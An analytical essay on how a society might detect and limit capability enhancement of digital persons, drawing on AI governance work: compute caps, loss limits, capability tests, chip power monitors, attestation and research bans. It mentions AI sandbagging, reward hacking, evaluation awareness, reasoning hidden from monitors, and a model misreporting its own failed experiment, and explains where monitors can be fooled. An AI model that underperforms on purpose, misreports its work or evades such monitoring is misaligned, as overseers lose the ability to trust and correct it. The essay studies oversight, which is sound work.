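The treaty's compute cap equals Davidson and Houlden's estimate for educating a human expert. If somebody discovered an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a brain, a legal training run could produce a system as capable as a human expert. So the treaty also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or would make violations harder to detect. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers as well as chip monitoring.

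They would need to, because the chips alone reveal little about this kind of research. In the study by Peter Barnett, who also worked on the treaty, about half of the innovations would have been possible with a fifth of the compute at which the treaty starts to require approval.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that banning research is controversial and normally a bad idea. According to Forethought, they justify a ban by estimating that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three every year. Forethought replies that this estimate is too high if most gains depend on scale. In that case, a cap without a ban would remain effective for longer than MIRI assumes.

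This reply is weaker than it appears, because the slower doubling time of 13 months comes from a budget of $10^{18}$ FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's cap. In the MIT extrapolation, a developer with a fixed budget near the cap would have lost almost nothing to scale dependence. The argument does support the claim that *future* methods may need more than $10^{24}$ FLOP to be worthwhile, and the cap would block those without any ban. Nobody can tell in advance what share of the remaining methods they make up.

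A ban that covered only algorithms would also miss improvements from better data, which contributed more than better recipes did in Patel and Han's experiments. Extending the ban to data would mean regulating the many people who collect, clean and write text.

California may try a narrower restriction, based on how AI research is done regardless of how much compute it uses. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that a November 2026 state report recommended giving the state the power to cap recursive self-improvement, which it describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. A company could presumably stay outside that definition by keeping a person involved, and so could a digital person with a human collaborator.

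None of these documents was meant for a society with digital members, and the treaty's thresholds make no sense when applied to a person. An upload running at $10^{18}$ FLOP/s learns all the time, so her training never stops. She would need official approval after less than three hours of life and would reach the prohibited level in under 12 days. A legislature would have to replace the training cap with a quota on the compute used to run a mind, and keep the ban on research.

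A ban on algorithms research would change most when applied to digital people. At an AI company, this research takes staff, chips and a budget, and an inspector can interview the staff. A digital person can do much of the work alone, by thinking. Human scientists can also keep thinking about a banned field at home, but this does little to undermine the law because they can't use the results to redesign their own brains. For an AI person who can edit its own code, working out a better algorithm may be most of what it takes to become more capable. An effective ban would therefore have to cover private thought, and no colleague would be there to report a violation.

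It would also be hard to say which thoughts are illegal, because there is no clear line between ordinary learning and algorithmic improvement. Someone who invents a better way to remember names has done a little of both, and an AI person that understands its own code may not experience them as different activities. Prior knowledge is also a problem, since someone who read about a forbidden method before the ban can't simply forget it.

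A better law would probably let people research and publish new algorithms freely but require a licence to *install* them in a mind. Medicine works roughly like this, since anyone may study a drug that only a doctor may prescribe. To enforce such a law, the state would have to be able to tell when someone changes a mind's algorithms, and neither a meter nor a ban on research would help it do so.

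### More compute and slower algorithms

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, lets hardware grow and holds back software, which is nearly the reverse of a quota. Under a deal between the United States and China, training runs would rise from $10^{26}$ FLOP to $10^{32}$ in 2035 while progress in algorithms slowed. Companies could still look for new algorithms, but they would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. The advantage is that very large models can reason in readable text, whereas smaller, more efficient ones may need an internal code that humans can't follow.

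Publishing dangerous algorithms is safe only if everyone with enough chips to use them is under observation, and backslashN thinks the Anthropic disclosure undermines that assumption. If a frontier model takes less compute than the planners believed, smaller clusters, which are easier to hide, become dangerous. Another commenter in the same discussion inferred that covert projects would be easier than the plan allows for, so the pause couldn't last as long. Going by Nesov's numbers, there still seems to be some time, but publishing every improvement under the plan reduces it.

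The main objection in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* is that if the deal collapsed, a software intelligence explosion would be much faster than it would have been without the plan. From about 2030, the plan would pause software progress just before AI could take over its own improvement, while total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes such an explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the plan would then take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

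The extra chips could even cause an explosion that would not otherwise have happened. If experiments are the bottleneck, as several economic models suggest, fixed hardware keeps progress slow no matter how many AI researchers there are. Plan A would supply the missing compute. Forethought therefore thinks the plan makes most sense to people who are already very pessimistic. If catastrophe is 99% likely anyway, a faster explosion can't make things much worse. But if the risk is 10% and a bottleneck would have prevented the explosion, the plan could greatly increase the danger.

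A country that left the deal could also install all the published but forbidden algorithms at once. Scale dependence makes it harder to prevent new ones, since good methods are easier to recognise on larger compute budgets.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges the problem and proposes that the United States and China deter each other from cheating. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working unless China kept sending them coded permission. China would put its own data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either side cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's chips.

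Forethought doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. If the United States cheats and China responds as promised, both countries lose all their data centres, which China could prevent by racing instead. The attack would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, because the cheater could otherwise rebuild quickly, and by then they would make up much of the economy. The cheater may also have copied its models and methods elsewhere before the attack, so China would suffer enormous losses and might still lose the race. Detection would have to be fast as well, because the intelligence explosion could be over within a few days.

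Forethought leans towards the opposite plan, which is to stop building chips and let software improve slowly under supervision. A government that does this can add hardware later if the software turns out to be hard to control, whereas one that builds the hardware first would have to persuade people to destroy very valuable data centres. The drawback is that algorithms leak more easily than chips. Forethought suggests improving security and favouring methods that depend on scale, which are of little use to a covert project with few chips. Forethought isn't certain that this plan is safer, and thinks the AI Futures Project isn't certain either.

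A society of digital persons under a hardware quota would have something close to Forethought's alternative, and it could borrow the idea of favouring scale-dependent methods. It could spend public money on algorithms that work only on compute budgets far above any personal quota, so that hospitals and laboratories could use them but individuals could not. Individuals could still look for small-scale methods, and those who pooled their hardware illegally would gain more than before.

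The quota would also have to limit the hardware that exists, not only the hardware people may use. If the city's data centres hold a thousand times as much compute as the law lets anyone run, a person who breaks the quota can increase her compute a thousandfold at once, on top of any gains from better algorithms. Rules based on measured ability, such as the shared limits on pretraining loss that Kaplan discusses, would at least cover both kinds of gain.

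## Detecting enhancement by testing ability

If a mind becomes more capable on the same hardware, its test scores should rise while its meter readings stay the same. A regulator could therefore test digital persons from time to time and look for anyone who does better than their hardware would predict. Statisticians call the gap between a measured value and a predicted one a residual. For a mind with compute $C$ it is

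$$r = S - \hat{S}(C)$$

where $S$ is the measured score and $\hat{S}(C)$ is the score that minds with standard algorithms usually get on that much compute. To obtain the prediction, the regulator would test many such minds at different quotas and fit a curve.

For AI models, curves like this worked fairly well while developers improved their models mainly by making them larger. Caputo (2025) observed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws in several jurisdictions largely assumed that larger pretraining runs would remain the way to increase ability, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering. The regulator would therefore have to fit the curve to the compute used to run a model as well as the compute used to train it.

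### A worked example

Suppose a digital person's hardware predicts a score of 130 on a scale like the Epoch Capabilities Index, and she scores 142. Her residual is 12 points. Scores vary among people with the same hardware and standard algorithms, say with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the test has a standard error of 2. Together these give $\sqrt{4^2 + 2^2} \approx 4.5$ points, and a 95% margin of about 8.8 points either way. Her residual is larger, so the regulator has a reason to investigate.

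The residual also gives a rough estimate of her gain in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the index, so her 12-point residual corresponds to a gain of about 6-fold ($2^{12/4.5}$). With the margin of error, the gain could be from 1.6-fold to 24-fold. A doubling of efficiency would usually go unnoticed, and even a fourfold gain would exceed the margin only about half the time.

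These error margins are realistic for a test of AI models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists OpenAI's o3 at 146.8, with a confidence interval of 143.9 to 148.9. The interval for the older GPT-4o is much wider, from 117.9 to 130.6.

A standard deviation of 4 points between people is more doubtful. The estimates Sotala collected for running a human-level mind range from $10^{11}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP/s. At 4.5 points per doubling, a spread that wide would be about 200 points, too large to detect any plausible residual. The regulator would at least need separate curves for uploads and engineered AIs.

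Comparing a mind with its own earlier score avoids most of this problem, because stable differences between people cancel out. Only the errors of the two tests remain, which gives a margin of about 5.5 points and makes gains above roughly 2.3-fold detectable. But this method misses anyone who was enhanced before the first test, and an AI person built with unusually good algorithms would never show a rise. The regulator should also compare each result with the first score, not just the previous one, because a rise of four points a year stays within the margin at each comparison but adds up to 20 points, or a 22-fold gain, over five years.

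The legislature would also have to decide whether to update the prediction. If everyone adopts a newly published algorithm and the regulator refits the curve, the residuals return to zero even though every mind is more capable. That is acceptable if the law is meant to keep people equal, but a law meant to cap capability has to keep using the old curve.

### Practice, study and good days

If enhancement is rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose a million digital persons take the test and 1,000 of them have secretly gained 12 points. With a threshold of 8.8 points above prediction, the test catches about 765 of the 1,000, but it also flags about 25,000 who are not enhanced. Only about 3% of those it flags are enhanced. If the regulator raises the threshold to 13.4 points, false alarms fall to about 1,350, but the test catches only 376 of the enhanced.

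Some of the innocent people guessed well or got questions that suited them, and they will probably score closer to their usual level next time. Retesting on new questions deals with this fairly well. Averaging four independent tests halves the standard error, and if the regulator does this on both occasions, the margin for a comparison with an earlier score falls from 5.5 points to 2.8. An unusually low score on the first test causes the same kind of false alarm, because it makes every later score look like a jump. But when the regulator predicts scores from hardware alone, most of the people flagged are gifted, and more testing only confirms their ability.

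Practice raises scores more permanently. Developers sometimes train AI models to do well on a particular benchmark. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to teaching a high school student to the SAT. A digital person who has taken the same kind of test every year will also have learned how to take it. A regulator can detect a gain from practice by changing the test's format, since the gain should mostly disappear when the questions look unfamiliar.

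New knowledge is the hardest case, because the gain in ability is real. Someone who has spent five years studying medicine will do better on medical questions in any format. The regulator could check how many subjects improved, since study usually improves a few, while a better general learning algorithm should improve most.

Ho and colleagues similarly estimated a single ability score for each AI model. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, this estimate accounted for 71% of the variation on average. Some of the exceptions, such as the Claude models' coding results, suggested specialisation.

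Still, a specialised profile does not prove that someone has merely studied. Installing a better arithmetic module also improves a single subject, and a broad education improves many. A test of learning might distinguish enhancement from study somewhat better. The regulator could measure how much of an invented language each person learns from a fixed number of operations, which depends less on what they already know. Good study habits would still affect the results, so the test would not be conclusive.

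### Pretraining loss as a shared limit

AI companies are debating a similar measurement problem. When Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve in November 2026, he proposed common limits for leading developers, based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. Pachocki argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one process, training a model to compress or predict a huge amount of text. Loss measures how well this training is going. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expects further transformative abilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

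Loss has advantages as a measure. It is a single number, it does not run out of hard questions as ordinary tests do, and a developer can measure it before the later stages of training. In a December reply, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report on a post, gives the figures. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

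| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. At 4.5 points per doubling of effective compute, that gap is equivalent to about a 30-fold increase. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Measurement error does not explain the differences, because the three models' scores on Epoch AI's public index are similar to these, and their confidence intervals do not overlap.

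The table also shows why a limit for both companies would require measuring loss on the same scale. OpenAI measures loss on its own computer code, and the two companies split text into different tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.65. Claude 1, from early 2023, had a loss of 0.313, less than half that of OpenAI's best model in late 2026. Applied to the reported losses, a limit of 0.7 would have ruled out Claude 1 and allowed every model OpenAI has built. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove most of this problem.

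The second drawback is that developers can game the measure. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues mainly from incentives. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company loses almost nothing if its loss looks worse than it could. A company that wanted a lower score on a broad capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, and an auditor has a better chance of catching a lie. Companies could also distort the measure without meaning to cheat, for example if a developer had good technical reasons to train a model on something other than predicting the next token, which would make its loss no longer comparable.

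Kaplan's third concern is that limiting pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in the reward of even one can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through later training at the same time. The automated audit's score for misaligned behaviour was 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, and 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2, where lower is better. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested. OpenAI worries about the opposite risk, that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning outside the text that monitors read.

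The first drawback would be the most serious for a digital society. Loss makes sense only for comparing minds that developers trained to predict text. A brilliant upload might be worse at predicting the next word than an ordinary language model, and a drug-like change to her emulated neurons could make her a much better scientist without improving her predictions.

### Progress that waits behind a limit

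The AI Futures Project still thinks a limit on loss would help. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examined a simple version in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least a few months. They think this is a good proposal, though not as good as other ways to slow AI down, and that a reasonable third party could compare companies fairly easily. They also expect people to notice the most blatant gaming, and the standard could then be improved. They are concerned that the limit doesn't cover later training, which alone may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, but they see this as a reason to add further limits rather than reject this one.

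Their larger worry is that companies would build up algorithmic improvements that the limit kept them from using in full. Someone could steal or leak these methods, and a company that broke the limit, or waited until it was relaxed, could catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues answer that the delay is still worth it unless the faster progress later does more harm than the extra time does good. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted the build-up, for example by limiting progress in pretraining algorithms.

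A cap on the measured ability of digital persons would have the same problem. Someone at the cap could spend ten years collecting better algorithms without installing any of them, and her scores would stay flat. If the cap then lapsed, she could install them all at once, and the earlier tests would have given no warning.

Kaplan would instead keep loss as an early warning and combine it with other measures. 机器之心 lists capability scores taken after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, with access to unreleased models. That access matters because, by Anthropic's own figures, its strongest internal model scored 186.3 in November while its best released model scored 179.4, a gap equivalent to nearly three times the effective compute. Likewise, a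 regulator who tests only registered digital persons would miss a more capable one that somebody runs in private.

### Tests that have become too easy

A test measures ability well only if it is neither too easy nor too hard. The S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues fitted flattens near 100%, where a large difference in ability makes little difference to the score. If a benchmark has $n$ independent questions and a slope of $s$, and the mind answers a fraction $p$ correctly, the standard error of its estimated ability is roughly

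$$\frac{1}{s\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

With 100 questions and a slope of 1, the error in estimated ability is 0.2 units at a score of 50% and 0.71 units at 98%. The leading AI models gained about 0.55 units a year in Ho and colleagues' data, so those errors correspond to about 4 and 16 months of progress. A perfect score sets a lower limit on ability but no upper limit. We can be 95% confident that a mind with a perfect score would get at least 97% of such questions right, which puts its ability at least 3.5 units above the difficulty of the test.

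METR has already had difficulty measuring the ability of a strong model. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that the model completes about half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and for many of those METR had to guess how long a human would take. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it, which is worse for a regulator worried about excessive ability.

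*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One task required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

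Open-ended tasks can measure higher levels of ability, but they need good judges. Human experts can grade arguments only if they can tell which are better. To test a digital person far more capable than those experts, a regulator could use problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as mathematical proofs. These would test only some of a mind's abilities. Contests between digital persons could test more, but they show only who is better, not how capable the winner is.

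### Benchmarks and real work

A high benchmark score may also be weak evidence of how useful a mind is. Epoch AI tested this by giving AI models its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grading the results by the standard it applies to employees. In the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that work at this level still fails the task, because a manager would have rejected or revised it.

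Some of the failures were basic errors of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about those models. The AIs generally did better at clearly defined tasks such as programming, which are also common in benchmarks because they are easy to grade.

In the November round, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own index. A single index can therefore rank minds without showing whether any of them can do the job.

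AI can perform much worse on real work than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the task lengths implied by benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Benchmarks may still be useful for ranking models, since real work is messier than a test. But a 12-point residual could reflect anything from a general improvement in thinking to an improvement only on tidy problems, and a legislature concerned with real-world power would want to know which.

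### A minimum of ability

A mind may also underperform on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR considered this possibility for OpenAI's GPT-5 and judged it unlikely. Scores can understate ability unintentionally too. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on real software problems without changing its language model, so a test of that model with only the original tools would have shown less than half of what it could do.

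Tests show a minimum of ability, not a maximum. If a digital person repeatedly scores 142 on fresh questions, the regulator can be confident that she has that ability. If she scores 130, that may be her best, or she may be holding back and able to score 160. This matters little for a medical licence, because the applicant wants to pass and the examiner only needs to know that she is good enough. A limit on enhancement reverses the incentive, because a digital person who scores high can lose some of her hardware or be investigated.

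A regulator could get more reliable evidence from situations where digital persons want to do well, such as professional exams, competitions and paid work. A result far above what is expected from someone's hardware would justify a closer look, whatever she scored on the official test. But no number of low scores can prove that she is not enhanced, so to clear a suspect the regulator would have to examine her code and memory as well.

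## Detecting enhancement by inspecting the mind and its activity

Suppose a digital person replaces her main algorithm overnight with one that is ten times as efficient, and goes on using her full quota. An inspector who compared the two days might find this:

| What the inspector checks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1 megawatt | 1 megawatt |
| Operations per second | $10^{18}$ | $10^{18}$ |
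| Type of computation | Thinking and learning | Thinking and learning |
| Fingerprint of her code | 7f3a… | c91e… |
| Fingerprint of her memories | Different every second | Different every second |

Only the code fingerprint shows the change, and correcting a spelling mistake in a comment would have altered the fingerprint just as much.

### Power and chip use

A mind that improves her algorithms still draws the same power if she performs as many operations as before. Her power use would drop only if she kept her old level of ability and ran fewer operations, and a regulator could hardly distinguish that drop from a few days of low activity.

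Power draw doesn't even reliably measure how many operations a chip performs. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy per operation on Nvidia's A100 chips and found a 25-fold range, from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule. Most of the range comes from the number format, since arithmetic on 8-bit whole numbers takes far less energy than on 32-bit decimals. They also calculated how much undeclared computation a power record might fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times everything the chip could do in the declared format. The figure fell to about 0.06 only under the tightest extra conditions, which include letting the inspector rerun the declared work.

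A counter on the chip would enforce a quota on operations better. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among what inspectors can verify now or in the near future. But even a perfect counter measures $C$ and not $A$. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, considers totals such as a model's training compute too coarse to show whether a developer is following most rules, and wants inspectors to have separate evidence of each piece of work.

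### The type of computation

A chip's routine readings can indicate what it is computing as well as how much. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine readings Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, memory use and power, sampled once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine chip models, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, without access to code, parameters or data.

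Those readings pass through software that the chip's owner controls and might falsify. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200 chip. From five seconds of current, they could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for language models that the classifier had not seen before. Inference only runs data forward through the network. Training stands out because each step also runs the errors backward and then updates the parameters. The update has to wait for memory, which causes a brief lull in the current.

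A monitor like this could notice someone training a successor on a machine registered only for thinking. It would be much less useful for detecting enhancement. Installing a new algorithm may only require copying a file, and a person who learns continually would keep setting off a training alarm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become too similar to distinguish reliably, even for ordinary AI models.

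*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that seems better suited to the problem. The monitor learns what permitted work looks like on one chip and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of forbidden work. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. For a digital person, the monitor would compare her activity with her own earlier pattern. An algorithm that changed the rhythm of her computation might well trigger it, even if the algorithm made her slower.

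The permitted work in the test was very simple, with a small language model reading prompts, generating text or sitting idle. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. No recording could cover everything a person does, so a new activity, such as her first piano lesson, might set off an alarm. Anyone who had enhanced herself before the recording would pass, because the reference would already include the enhancement. Kimpson found a similar weakness in the monitor, which can miss hidden training if training also took place during the recording. False alarms would also be a burden. One every 8.8 hours is about 1,000 a year for each chip, though this rate is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm.

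### Fingerprints of code

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. A regulator who has approved a piece of software can keep its hash and check later that a machine still runs that version. In attestation, secure hardware in the machine computes the software's hash and signs it, so the owner can't simply report the approved hash while running something else.

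Companies already sell attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which runs language models in protected virtual machines. A public policy lists the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its standing instructions. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI models while they run, including attestation, and found that fifteen already had a commercial technical basis. None was adequate against a hostile state that operates the hardware. A digital person is a weaker opponent than a state, but if she owns the computer she lives on, she has the state's main advantage, physical access to the hardware.

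An inspector may also want evidence that the approved code did the actual thinking. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), most inference on Nvidia chips is reproducible down to the last bit if someone has recorded the exact parameters, software and inputs. The inspector can therefore rerun a random sample and compare. If a fraction $p$ of the work ran on other code, the chance that $k$ samples include at least one such case is

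$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With 1% of the work on unapproved code, 300 samples give a 95% chance of catching it.

The comparison is sensitive because computers round their results. On most machines, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ comes out as 0.6. A faster method that adds the same numbers in a different order usually changes the last digits, so even mathematically identical shortcuts such as FlashAttention are detectable. This matters for uploads because these are the shortcuts they could adopt most easily.

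A fingerprint or a rounding error reveals a change, but it doesn't show whether the new version is better. To find out, someone has to run both versions on the same tasks and count the operations each one uses, which gives the compute-equivalent gain directly. This would be practical for widely shared code. If a million uploads use the same simulation program, engineers can measure a new release once, on volunteers or on emulated brain tissue, and identify it by its hash wherever it runs.

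### Rice's theorem

No checking program can work out the capabilities of every program from its code. A checker that could do so for a given mind would make testing that mind unnecessary. The limit follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which concerns the answers a program gives, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property.

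For example, suppose a regulator had a checker that could always determine whether a program would get full marks in a certain mathematics exam. An engineer could then use it to answer a question about any other program, $P$:

1. Write a new program that begins by running $P$ and ignores the result.
2. If $P$ finishes, have the new program write out the correct exam answers, which the engineer has stored in it.
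3. Give the new program to the checker.

The new program gets full marks if $P$ finishes, and writes nothing if $P$ runs for ever. The checker's verdict would therefore reveal whether $P$ finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

The theorem applies to what a program outputs, not how fast it runs, but a similar argument shows that no procedure can determine for every program whether it always finishes within, say, $n^2$ steps on an input of length $n$. So a regulator cannot fully automate assessing efficiency either.

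Both results assume unlimited memory. On a real machine with $M$ bits of memory, a checker could follow a program until it either finished or returned to an earlier state, but that could take $2^M$ steps, which is infeasible in practice.

The theorem still allows people to prove things about a *particular* program, as computer scientists have done for merge sort. A regulator can study individual versions, approve those it understands and refuse everything else, though this also keeps people from using harmless versions that nobody has examined yet. The regulator can also run tests with a time limit. A test that gives a mind an hour on each of 1,000 questions is certain to end, but it shows only what the mind did with those questions in that time.

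The bigger problem for digital persons is that approving a mind's code doesn't limit what the mind can learn. A spreadsheet program has the same fingerprint whether it holds a shopping list or a national budget, and a person running on approved code can likewise learn a better way to multiply or plan without changing the code's fingerprint. A legislature that wants to stop only efficiency-driven enhancement might consider this freedom to learn an advantage.

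### Parameters, memories and thoughts

A hash of a whole mind would be useless because learning constantly changes the parameters. The regulator would have to hash the mind's machinery separately from what the mind has learned. That may be easy for an AI person whose learning program is a separate file. An upload's simulation code is also separate from the strengths of her synapses, but a change that mimics a drug could alter the synapses without changing the code.

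To catch such edits, an inspector could check that every change to the parameters came from the approved learning rule. Retraining the mind and comparing the parameters would not work. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that small differences in rounding and scheduling grow over millions of steps, so the same recipe on the same machines gives different parameters each time.

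*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that checks short stretches of training instead. While a language model trains, the system records the model's intermediate states and gives their hashes to the client. The client can later choose a few steps, have secure hardware run them again and compare the results. Of the techniques here, this one comes closest to separating learning from enhancement, because a memory formed through the approved rule would pass the check but a synapse edited by hand would not.

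Nobody has tried this on anything like a person, and the records would take a lot of storage. At one byte for each of $10^{14}$ synapses, a single snapshot of an upload would take up 100 terabytes, and daily snapshots would fill about 36 petabytes a year. The check also shows only that a change was irregular, not how much more efficient the mind became.

Even an inspector with complete access to a mind's parameters could not measure its capability by reading them either. Scher and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes find features in a network that are associated with certain inputs or outputs, but that its deeper workings remain effectively opaque.

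The content of thought reveals more about intentions. Some AI models reason in ordinary text, and an inspector who read it might find a plan to install a better algorithm. The inspector might also see that a model now solves a familiar problem in half as many steps, though practice has the same effect. Reading the text works only as long as it is readable and reflects the real reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have told METR that their models don't use designs that reason in an internal code, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. An upload would think in patterns of firing neurons, which would be much harder to translate.

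### Checking limits on research

A regulator could also look for the research that makes enhancement possible. MIRI's draft treaty would ban some research on AI algorithms. To verify the ban, inspectors would interview people who had worked on forbidden topics, track where they were employed and place auditors in organisations whose work was hard to distinguish from forbidden research. Each country would also set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries.

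These measures depend on having few people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. They concede that a project with a few researchers and ordinary computers might escape notice. In a talk about the plan, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) said that verifying the ban "looks pretty hard" and called it one of the plan's weak points.

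It would be harder still among digital persons, who could do much of the research alone by thinking. The treaty's commentary also notes that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous research. A chip monitor may be unable to distinguish a person working out a better learning rule from one planning a meal.

The treaty's rule on training methods would carry over better. Medium-sized training runs may use only methods from an approved list, and inspectors would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of forbidden research. A regulator could enforce a licence for installing new algorithms by applying the same rule to the code that a digital person runs on.

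Plan A takes almost the opposite approach. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* recommends "total research transparency", under which the leading AI projects would make nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments public. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments there. Planned Obsolescence, whose author evaluates AI companies at METR, argues that checking compliance would become almost trivial because outsiders could inspect the research themselves.

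Current audits are far more limited. METR had to decide in advance what to ask the companies, which could redact what it published. This has been compared to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner about unlocked doors.

Publication would also give inspectors a standard for efficiency. If everyone knows the best methods, engineers can measure the highest ability they reach on a given quota. If that level is 140 points, someone who repeatedly scores 150 is probably using an unpublished method or extra hardware. This standard would produce fewer false alarms than a comparison with average minds, because a gifted person with ordinary algorithms would be less likely to exceed it.

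It would also miss more, because a person who scores 138 might be using a secret method, or a public one that she has no licence to install. Engineers would have to keep testing combinations of published methods at every quota size, since the gains do not simply multiply. The AI Futures Project very roughly estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under this policy, so some methods would stay secret. Large datasets would be harder to get out of the data centres, because the plan limits outgoing traffic to about one megabyte a second.

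### Privacy when the mind is data

Even a power probe could intrude on a digital person's thoughts. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which attackers recovered the design and parameters of neural networks from physical signals, and reconstructed users' text from the activity of mixture-of-experts models. A regulator who only wanted to classify computation could reduce the risk by sampling slowly, as Rahman and Tajdari did.

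Engineers have proposed audits of AI models that would reveal only the verdict. In Cankaya's design, the developer keeps complete records and gives the inspector only their hashes, which prevents anyone from altering the records later. The inspector then picks records at random. The developer puts them into a sealed computer with no outside connection, which checks them and releases an answer in a form both sides agreed on beforehand.

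In a companion proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) suggest tapping every cable into and out of a data centre and hashing all the traffic. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Neither system exists yet, and *Additional research for Plan A* still lists privacy-preserving auditing among the research needed.

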